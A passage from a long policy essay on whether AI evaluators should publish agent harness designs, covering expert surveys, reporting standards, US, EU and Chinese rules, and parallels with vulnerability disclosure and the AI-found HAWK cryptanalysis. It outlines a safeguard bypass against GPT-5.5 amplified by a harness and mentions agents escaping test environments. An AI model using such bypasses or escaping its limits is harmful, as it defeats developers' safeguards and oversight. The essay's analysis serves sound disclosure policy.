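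Cotra acknowledged that the result depended on whom she asked. She said she had tried to include every major school of thought, and her sample did include people who disagreed with her. Soares, who doubted that anyone would make good use of the measurements, answered that he had no idea. Habryka leaned positive but said the details mattered. He would have opposed a $5 million project to train language models on many games, but thought training projects under $1 million were probably good.

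Habryka's answer is a reason not to apply the survey's result to agent designs. Cotra asked about funding benchmarks and forecasts, not about publishing harness code or prompts. Her email also described the downside as faster progress toward superhuman AI, so the replies are little evidence of whether publication would help criminals. Everyone she asked already worked on existential risk. They probably worry more than most people about speeding up AI, which makes their support more striking, but the survey left out many others whom a harmful publication could affect.

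The funding went ahead as two separate calls for proposals. In its call for agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy refused to consider projects that mainly aimed to improve agent design, but accepted that researchers might incidentally improve a design while testing agents on a new benchmark. This is close to Christiano's position on results that are hard to separate from designs. The benchmark call had funded $25 million in grants by July 2024.

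No later survey or vote appears to have asked researchers whether evaluators should publish agent designs. AE Studio's 2024 survey came closest, but its question covered alignment research in general, and AE Studio recruited nearly all the participants through forum posts. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks areas of research on AI reliability and security. Six of the ten areas its participants found most promising involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but support for evaluations doesn't show how much detail people want published.

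### Majority or consensus

Christiano and ARC Evals disagreed less about the unilateralist's curse than their decisions suggest. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano wrote that small groups shouldn't act alone against a consensus view of the risk. But he believed that most AI safety researchers supported sharing such information, and said he would become more skeptical if a majority in some relevant community opposed it. Without such a majority, he thought the decision should rest on the best estimates of harms and benefits. He saw no safe default, because keeping the public ignorant of what AI can do could also lead to catastrophe.

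ARC Evals also guessed that most of the relevant people would have approved a fuller report, and that publishing one would therefore not have been "unduly unilateralist". It still made the redactions because some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns. In effect, ARC Evals wanted something closer to consensus than the majority support Christiano wanted, and so gave a worried minority a temporary veto.

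Such a veto is prone to the opposite error, as the table shows. The more reviewers an evaluator consults, the more likely it is that one will object, even to a useful report. ARC Evals had a better reason to be cautious, which was that it was uncertain itself, even about its guess at majority support. A cost-benefit analysis can account for that uncertainty without giving any reviewer a veto.

### When a small improvement turns out to be large

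A team may publish a design change that it believes raises benchmark scores by two points and later learn that it raises scores on other tasks by thirty. Weighing the risks and benefits beforehand will not prevent this if the team's estimate is wrong. If several teams find the same change, the one that most underestimates its effect is also the most likely to publish it.

An invented example shows how much a small chance of error can matter. Suppose publishing does 4 units of net good if the improvement is small, which is 95% likely, and 95 units of net harm if it is large. The expected value of publishing immediately is

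0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 95 = −0.95

So publishing at once is slightly worse than never publishing, even though it would probably do good. The team might instead test the change on more models and tasks first, with a delay that reduces the value by 1 unit. If the test reliably identifies a large improvement and the team then withholds it, the expected value is 0.95 × 4 − 1 = 2.8. Testing first is then better than both alternatives, and it would still be better than never publishing if the delay reduced the value by any amount less than 3.8 units.

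Consulting other people can't replace the test, because a vote can cancel out mistakes that differ from person to person but not a mistake that everyone makes. OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3 sound routine, and a panel of reviewers reading a description of them might well have unanimously approved publication. The outcome of a vote, like that of the test, depends on whether someone has measured the effect.

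Christiano wrote that his position would become stronger if a better agent design could make existing models transformative, because the most important task would then be to notice this hidden ability and slow the development of models beyond GPT-4. This is a good argument for telling people quickly that the ability exists, but a much weaker one for publishing the design, since people could respond to a believable result without being able to reproduce it.

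### What waiting costs

When the decision is close, waiting is the better choice because nobody can take back published code. But withholding isn't fully reversible either. A detailed account of GPT-4's weaknesses could have informed policymakers in 2023. If it were first published in 2026, policymakers would learn almost nothing from it about current agents, and any decision they had made without it would already have taken effect.

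Beth Barnes made a related argument about models in *The most important graph in AI right now*. A company can withdraw a model after releasing it, unless it has let people download the model itself. Delaying the release can therefore be more dangerous than releasing it, because outside experts may lose their chance to warn people before the company builds something more powerful. Harness code is more like a downloadable model, since its creator can't withdraw it once it's published, so her argument supports publishing results early more than it supports publishing designs early.

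A temporary delay can also become permanent if nobody has to reconsider it. In 2023, ARC Evals said it might release the withheld material once the risk was clearly minimal or further analysis had made it confident enough. It set no date for that analysis and didn't say how much confidence would be enough. The organization, now called METR, later became far more open, but a less conscientious one could have used the same wording to withhold its work indefinitely.

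## How AI disclosure norms are set and what they require

When ARC Evals decided what to leave out of its 2023 report, it had almost no outside rules to follow. Several organizations have since written reporting standards for AI evaluations, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws on what large AI developers must disclose. Most of the reporting standards call for some description of the harness. They also let evaluators leave out sensitive details, but they give little guidance on whether a particular prompt or memory method is sensitive.

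### Who can require or prevent disclosure

AI developers have the most direct control because they decide which of their employees' papers to release, and outsiders need their permission to test an unreleased model. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR had more freedom in its 2026 risk report, which the companies could redact but not block. An evaluator who tests a public model needs no such contract, but the terms of service may still give the developer some influence, as they did in the 2024 hacking study whose authors withheld their prompt at OpenAI's request.

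Developers also supply some of the elicitation methods. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the company gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. If that guidance is confidential, an evaluator can use it to measure a model better but can't fully explain the method. OpenAI also asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models in Codex, its coding agent. That test is easier to disclose because the command-line version of Codex is open source, so an evaluator can simply name it.

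Conferences and journals can reject papers that omit too much. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) notes that the checklist mainly covers how a model was trained, so it only partly applies to agent evaluations. NeurIPS doesn't reject a paper just for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. It also asks authors how they will limit misuse of any high-risk models or data they release. Journals can let reviewers see material that readers can't, as *Nature* did with the chemistry agent Coscientist. But many agent evaluations appear only as company reports, blog posts or preprints, which no editor checks.

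Funders can set conditions before any work starts. Open Philanthropy, for example, declined to consider benchmark projects aimed mainly at improving agents. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) recommends that funders require full disclosure of test settings as a condition of grants and give researchers access to models.

Only governments can impose duties on unwilling developers. Standards bodies usually can't force anyone to comply, but other organizations pick up their wording. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance on benchmark tests in January 2026, and by July an international network of government AI institutes was referring evaluators to it for advice on agents.

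### From GPT-2 to the present

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. It published a paper and a small version but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent computer science graduates had built and released their own copy.

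Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the model's danger for publicity. But outsiders could check much of OpenAI's reasoning because it named the harms it feared, explained how the model worked, watched for misuse, and released what it had withheld when the harms did not appear.

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. The report cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons, without saying which applied to which detail. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change.

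Other laboratories have also become more restrictive. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its work on AI capabilities because it did not want to speed up progress. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had added layers of internal review and now delayed generative AI papers it considered strategically important by six months. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 between the last two editions, though some of the questions also changed, so part of the fall may come from a harder test.

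The laboratories are more open about harnesses. OpenAI released the code of Codex's command-line version and explained the two settings that raised its ARC-AGI-3 score. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a guide that recommends, among other things, having an agent keep a progress file so that a later session can continue the work. Anthropic may consider such advice harmless. Publishing it is also good business, because customers who build better agents will probably pay to use the model more, while a published training method would mostly help competitors.

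OpenAI and Anthropic have promised in writing to publish information about their evaluations, but each company decides what its promise covers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model, and Anthropic's promise to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details".

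### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Readers can usually see that information is missing, but not why. Sutskever's remark was unusually frank, and without it nobody outside the company could have known how much weight safety had carried in OpenAI's decision to withhold details about GPT-4.

Whether a developer has shown withheld material to anyone else is a useful clue to why it was withheld. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep a hacking prompt from the public, but rarely from a government institute that studies hacking. If a company refuses to show a harness to a trusted reviewer bound by confidentiality, its reason is probably commercial, or the material may be embarrassing. Agreeing to share the harness is weaker evidence that the company fears misuse, because companies also share trade secrets under contract.

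The details a company withholds also suggest its reason for withholding them. A working attack on real software is useful to criminals but has little value to a rival laboratory. Test costs and failure counts may interest a rival but would hardly help a criminal, so a company that withholds them on safety grounds should explain why.

A company's reason for withholding information also affects what would lead it to release that information. OpenAI tied the release of GPT-2 to evidence of misuse and released the model when it found none. A trade secret has no such condition, and its owner will normally keep it for as long as it is valuable.

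None of these clues works well when a company says it is withholding a design to avoid speeding up AI. Publishing the design would speed up its competitors, so safety and commercial reasons justify the same redactions. Anthropic gave both reasons when it redacted METR's November 2026 report. Readers can't tell from the redactions how much each reason mattered, but someone with access to the full text could judge whether the safety reason would have been enough on its own. This is a good reason to give an evaluator like METR full access, even if it can't publish everything it sees.

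### What reporting standards require about the harness

STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed of the recent standards and was written after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests of whether a model can supply information that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to apply to hacking and to AI that improves itself. A company's report can earn zero, half a point or a full point on each of 28 criteria.

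A report on an agent must describe the harness or how the evaluators developed it, along with the agent's tools and environment, to earn half a point for elicitation. If the harness is open source, its name is enough. A full point requires a high level of detail, including how the evaluators designed the prompts, example prompts where possible, and the limits on time or tokens. McCaslin and colleagues argue that outsiders can't verify that evaluators got a model's best performance, so they need enough information to judge the attempt.

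Another criterion covers whether the evaluators tried different test conditions and what the results were. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues show a model's average rising from 47.3% to 52.6% with "additional scaffolding". Their table shows how much the extra software contributed but not how it works.

STREAM does not penalize evaluators for omitting details that would create security risks, "reveal proprietary methods, or otherwise be inappropriate to share publicly". But evaluators must confirm that they gave the details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide a statement about them. For example, if the quality of the elicitation depends on a secret method, the independent party should vouch for that quality.

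In OpenAI's playbook, what an evaluator should report depends on the claim they want to make. Someone who claims to have found the most a model can do should report the harness, tools, effort and cost, and explain why a capable user could reasonably have done the same. Someone who compares two models should report the setup both models shared. Someone who tests safeguards should describe the attack strategy and the harness that carried it out.

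OpenAI recommends describing an agent's score as a result for one harness and budget, not as the limit of the model's ability. In one of its examples, GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness condensed older material instead of losing it. In another, from AISI's tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and they were still improving at 100 million.

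Another of its examples comes close to the limit of what anyone should publish. AISI found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, then used Codex to build a harness that made the attack stronger. The harness inserted the same bypass pattern into the conversation and preserved it across turns. OpenAI published this outline of the attack but not the pattern. The outline explains why the attack was serious, though it may also suggest the method to attackers.

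OpenAI makes its whole list of recommended details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It doesn't define those concerns or ask anyone independent to check them. The phrase would cover an ordinary trade secret as well as a dangerous attack.

Canada's innovation department, ISED, is stricter about which reasons justify withholding details. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the international network of AI institutes, recommends maximum transparency by default. Evaluators should give enough detail about the system and its settings for others to repeat the test or see how it relates to their own use. They may withhold details that "could enable misuse, compromise safety, or undermine evaluation validity". The last reason mainly concerns keeping test questions out of training data. ISED does not list trade secrets as a reason. It also asks evaluators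 to disclose their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge possible bias.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) excludes agent evaluations because they raise extra questions about harness design and test environments, and it refers evaluators to NIST, METR and others for those. It does recommend that evaluators who improve their test setup in several rounds record what they changed, why, and how each change affected the results. For an agent, such a log would be excellent evidence that the evaluators had tried hard, but it would be sensitive because it would also be a guide to building a better agent. It resembles the account of strengths and weaknesses that ARC Evals withheld in 2023.

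NIST's guidance covers agents, but following it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until March 31, 2026. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) praises the draft for treating the harness, the budget and the rules for stopping an agent as settings that evaluators need to choose deliberately. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the section on sharing data, which lists the release of transcripts as an "emerging practice", but asks NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe. The Princeton researchers had read transcripts of a customer service test and found that agents most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the overall scores did not reveal.

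NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from late 2025, explains why the agency's testing center values transcripts. The center had been running a programming benchmark with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation specified no preferred setting, and the center noticed the difference only by reading transcripts that others had posted. Evaluators who can't share transcripts because of "concerns about commercial secrecy", or because the test is private, can instead describe their settings and how they checked for cheating.

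| Guidance from | What to report about the harness | Reasons to withhold | What to provide instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | A description of the harness or its development, with much more detail for full credit | Security, proprietary methods or other good reasons | A statement from an independent party that has seen the details |
| OpenAI | Harness, tools, budget and elicitation methods | Security or confidentiality | Nothing specified |
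| ISED | Enough to repeat the test or judge its relevance | Misuse, safety or the validity of the test | A high-level description, with more for trusted parties |
| NIST | Transcripts, or a representative sample | Commercial secrecy or private tests | Settings and methods of review |

Suppose an evaluator raises a model's score from 20% to 50% with a new way of managing an agent's memory, but doesn't want to publish the method. OpenAI's wording lets the evaluator withhold it just by treating it as confidential. Under STREAM, an independent party would have to see the method before the evaluator could withhold it. Because a memory method is neither an attack nor a test question, ISED's guidance would favor publishing it unless the evaluator could show that it helped people misuse AI.

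The guidance is unclear when an evaluator's only concern is that publishing a method would speed up AI progress. None of the three documents lists this as a reason to withhold information. STREAM's phrase "otherwise be inappropriate" is broad enough to include it, but the terms "safety" and "security" are too vague to tell whether they do. ARC Evals' reviewers were divided on this question in 2023.

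### What governments require

Legislators have mostly concerned themselves with developers' overall assessments of risk, and they have usually given regulators more information than the public.

Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to test their most capable models with up-to-date elicitation, which can include harnesses and tools, and to run evaluations that meet standards of validity and reproducibility. They send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample can be the record of a whole run. The public, including independent researchers, gets at most a summary, from which developers may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial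 information.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to publish the design of the agents they used in testing. They may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

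This rule is the most useful so far for distinguishing safety reasons from commercial ones, because a developer has to state its reason. Its usefulness depends on how much detail the developer gives. Readers learn little from "We removed two paragraphs to protect trade secrets", though the developer can't later claim that safety was its only concern. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year needed less than that, so some very capable models may not require a report at all.

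The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further on testing. That version would have required developers to keep, though not publish, records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. For an agent, those records would have to include a good deal about the harness. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

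The US government learns much more about AI models than it publishes. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes agreements that let NIST's testing center examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, sometimes in classified facilities. Developers often give the center versions with weaker safeguards or none. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of models the public had never used. The companies can show government testers things they would never put in a public report, but outsiders can't check the testers' work.

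A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that in practice the system works like licensing. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Secrecy seems much harder to justify for the rules of the testing program than for the results of a test for weapons knowledge, because the rules contain no dangerous details and companies and the public need to know what the government expects.

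In October, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Under these practices, organizations that train or test such agents should tell the government about incidents and near misses. They should also share details with the public "where appropriate", as early as feasible. An account of how an agent escaped its test environment can reveal something about its tools and harness, so the organization has to judge how much detail is appropriate to publish.

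Outside auditors may soon see more of this material. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before seeing them. An auditor could check whether a company had a good reason to withhold an agent's design, but readers would benefit only if the auditor published its conclusion.

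In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and simplifies licensing for new open-source exports. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

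If the draft becomes law, publishing a design will change its legal status. A Chinese laboratory might need a license to send a controlled, unpublished harness to a foreign evaluator, but it could send the same harness freely once the design was public. The rule could therefore make it harder to have a foreign institute check a sensitive result confidentially than to have it check one whose design is already public, even though confidential review is supposed to be the safer option.

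### What researchers and companies disclose in practice

Published evaluations disclose much less than most of these standards require. Moghadasi and Ghaderi began their audit after finding two reports that used different harnesses and gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same programming benchmark. One used the benchmark's official harness, but even that was hard to identify because its maintainers had since changed the version label.

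The audit covered twelve well-known benchmark papers, eight on agents and four on older tests that just ask a model questions. It scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it specified the benchmark, the harness, the model's settings, the cost and the types of failure. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the papers on older tests 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and none identified the exact software environment in a way that later changes couldn't affect.

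These averages are rough because one person did the scoring and some decisions could have gone the other way. For example, the original SWE-bench paper scored zero for its harness because it tested models with a plain prompt and no agent. Another auditor might have marked the harness as not applicable, which would have raised the paper's overall score by a quarter. The absence of any cost figures is harder to dispute.

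Gringras and Salahshoor conducted a much larger audit. They used a language model to extract information from 18,574 papers that test AI models in fields including medicine, law, education, programming and science, and could read the full text of 4,766. Of the 3,052 papers whose settings they could fully assess, only 36, or 1.18%, disclosed every setting that applied. The share was 2.42% for programming papers and zero for the 705 education papers they checked. The overall share rose from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for those from the first months of 2026.

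Papers report some settings much more often than others. About 72% of the full papers described the prompting strategy, 21% of those testing models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those testing models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Many authors probably gave the model no tools and didn't think to mention it, but a reader who doesn't know this could easily mistake a plain model's failure for an agent's. About half the abstracts made such mistakes more likely by drawing conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested.

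Few of these omissions can have much to do with dangerous information. A researcher can report that a model had no web access, or that a test cost $400, without helping anyone build a better agent. Prompts are more useful to an imitator, yet papers describe their prompting strategy more often than anything else on the list. However, a short description such as "we gave no examples" reveals much less than a full prompt. Most omissions in academic papers seem to result from habit, limited space or a lack of pressure from editors. Stricter checklists could fix many of them without forcing anyone to publish a sensitive design.

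Commercial agents are different because their harnesses are part of a product. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents and found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that could work with a high degree of independence. For most of these products, developers have published neither the results nor the design, so readers can't weigh the results against the secrecy of the design.

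## Comparison with computer security and cryptography

Computer security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades and, unlike AI evaluators, have rules that set deadlines for it. Someone who finds a flaw in a program has information that could help users protect themselves or help criminals attack them. Most finders now report the flaw privately and publish it after a deadline. Cryptographers, who design and attack codes, usually publish an attack in full, although a team at Google broke with that custom in 2026.

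### From full disclosure to deadlines

In the 1990s, supporters of full disclosure immediately posted everything they knew about a security flaw, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. They argued that vendors (the companies or projects that make the software) ignored private reports, and that users couldn't defend themselves against flaws they didn't know about. Their opponents told only the vendor and kept quiet until a fix was ready, because many attackers could use a published flaw but couldn't have found it themselves.

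In October 2000, CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving them, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, who objected that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". He also thought CERT/CC could not please both camps with this compromise.

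The 45-day rule is still in force. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows less time if attackers are already using a flaw, and more if the fix requires a change to a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. Vendors can negotiate, but CERT/CC makes the final decision.

People now call this general approach coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the vendor, the vendor has a limited time to repair the software, and the finder then publishes the details. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team then set a deadline of 90 days. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline and published only 95 of them before users could get a fix. One vendor's response time improved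 by 40% over seven years, though there was no comparison group.

In November 2026, Project Zero stopped giving vendors that met its deadline another 30 days for users to install the fix, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic, whose models now find many flaws, cut its own deadlines in the same week, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

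| Organization | Days from private report to publication |
|---|---|
| Project Zero, now | 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2, 2027 | 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 3, 2028 | 30 |
| CERT/CC | 45, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | 30 for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others |

Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws. Project Zero allows the same time for every flaw, because severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it.

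Both organizations shortened their deadlines mainly because a flaw no longer stays secret for long. Suppose other people independently find a flaw once every 60 days on average. The chance that nobody else has found it after *t* days is then e^(−*t*/60), which is 61% after 30 days and 22% after 90. In practice, other people can find a flaw much faster than this. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security researcher, reported a flaw in an online store and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, there are 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. These figures include only people who told the vendor, and criminals can use the same AI tools.

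Vendors consulted by Project Zero warned that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that a strict deadline could push them to fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious ones. They also warned that some vendors might stop trying, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. The gradual schedule addresses the first objection better than the other two.

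### When the proof is a working attack

Deadlines matter more because researchers often can't prove that a flaw exists without showing how to use it. A vague report may describe a real flaw or an AI model's mistake. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) explains that GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received so many worthless AI-written reports that it now requires a working proof of concept, meaning code that exploits the flaw. That code would also be useful to an attacker.

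Project Zero publishes such code after the deadline. It has argued that this seldom helps attackers, because the code usually covers one step of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to complete the rest could probably find another flaw. This was a good argument when completing the attack took an expert, but it is weaker now that an AI agent can do much of the work.

Fixing a flaw also reveals it, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and see what changed. Anand did this with security fixes for React, a popular toolkit for building websites, and had a working attack in 30 minutes with a language model's help. This used to take an experienced person days. Project Zero now assumes that attackers need no time, so it has dropped the extra month.

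Even a hint may be enough for someone to work out the details a publisher withheld. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can now turn public clues into working attacks. Project Zero once considered it harmless to announce that it had reported a flaw in a particular part of Android, since all complex software has flaws. An outline of a harness is the same kind of clue, because a coding agent can write the missing code.

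When a security result reveals the attack method, researchers who follow coordinated disclosure send both to the vendor before publishing. The vendor can check the attack, has a strong reason to keep it secret, and can defend against it. Agent evaluators have no obvious equivalent of the vendor, but they need one less often because a test score doesn't include the harness. Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt from their 2024 hacking study, for example, and readers could have judged the study without it.

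### Flaws found and flaws fixed in 2026

The disclosure system assumes that vendors can repair flaws about as fast as people report them, and in 2026 they could not. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws published that year passed 100,000 on November 13, more than twice the total for 2025.

The gap is clearest in Anthropic's search of open-source software, which used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study by the security company Tuskira of the 1,596 verified flaws that Anthropic reported over about nine weeks. Anthropic reported about 25 flaws a day, and maintainers repaired about 1.5 a day. Only about 6% had a public fix when Tuskira checked, although some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Outside firms confirmed 90.8% of the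 reports they reviewed.

The Next Web compares 97 fixes with 1,094 confirmed serious flaws, which would be about 9%. These are probably the same fixes that Tuskira counts, because 97 is about 6% of 1,596.

It is hard to tell whether the share improved later. After five months, the security company VulnCheck reviewed the data Anthropic had published about its search and found many discrepancies. The data also covered only a small fraction of Anthropic's findings.

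Much of this work falls on small teams. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security messages a month to about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Rushed fixes can also cause damage. Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple all had outages in one week of November, and Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that suggests rushed fixes were responsible.

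Nate Soares worries that people might learn of a danger from AI evaluations and still do nothing useful. Computer security has a milder form of this problem. Most maintainers respond to reports within hours, but they don't have time to fix everything. A harness that only finds flaws faster would lengthen their backlog. Publishing one that also writes and tests repairs would be much better for defenders, because it could shorten the backlog.

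### Why cryptographers publish attacks

No test can show directly that a cipher is secure. The best evidence is that many capable people have tried to break it and failed. They can only try properly if they know the design and earlier attacks. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a related rule that cryptographers have followed since the 19th century, a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

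In the United States, academics had to defend their freedom to publish cryptography research. Governments did most serious cryptography in secret until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The next year, an employee of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, warned a professional society for engineers in a letter that publishing papers on cryptography could violate arms-export rules. At a conference that autumn, Hellman presented his students' papers himself on the advice of Stanford's lawyers. In 1978, the government placed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests.

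The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought an agreement with universities. A study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended in 1981 that authors send their papers to the NSA before publication. The review was voluntary, and authors could ignore the agency's requests. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

A voluntary system can't stop someone who has a copy of a paper from publishing it. In 1989, Xerox decided not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its employee Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected to it. John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist, got a copy and posted it online. Whether this was an example of the unilateralist's curse or a useful act of dissent depends on whether the NSA was right about the paper.

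Secrecy protected people in one well-known case. By 1974, IBM's designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack. They strengthened the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that banks came to rely on, against the method and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered and published it around 1990. Secrecy had kept the method from attackers for about 15 years, but also from other designers, some of whom had built ciphers that it could break, such as Japan's FEAL.

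### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. An international team designed it to resist future quantum computers. By July 2026 it had reached the third round of a NIST competition, but nobody had deployed it.

On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. HAWK hides its secret key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Claude found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had used before. Exploiting it lets an attacker search a lattice of about half the size, and the difficulty of such searches grows exponentially with size.

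Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack lowers the number of operations needed to break HAWK-512, one of the two versions meant for real use, from 2^150 to 2^108. For HAWK-1024, the number falls from 2^288 to 2^182. Breaking either version is still far from feasible. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target, the number fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's code breaks HAWK-256 in under four hours on one server.

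Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and on July 28 it published everything about the attack itself, including the code. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK the next day. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said that doubling the parameter size would restore HAWK's security but make it uncompetitive. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) quotes Léo Ducas, one of the designers, as saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. He saw the result as ordinary research rather than a crisis.

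Keeping the attack secret might not have worked for long. Saarinen (2026) observes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that HAWK's team already knew most of the attack's ingredients, and Leiden University reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. But Anthropic had already shown by then that an attack existed, which may have helped that person.

The claim that HAWK is weaker than its designers thought does not depend on how the weakness was found. Cryptography Engineering (2026), a cryptography blog, notes that anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. But running the code can't confirm the separate claim that an AI model found the attack mostly by itself, in about 60 hours and for about $100,000.

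Anthropic describes the agent behind that second claim in general terms. It used a harness similar to Claude Code, in which several agents exchanged messages and had access to mathematical software and published papers. The main idea came from two of these agents. The first rejected it, and the second then found a way to make it work. The human helped with tasks such as keeping track of ideas. The announcement links to the research papers but not to the harness code or a transcript of the HAWK work.

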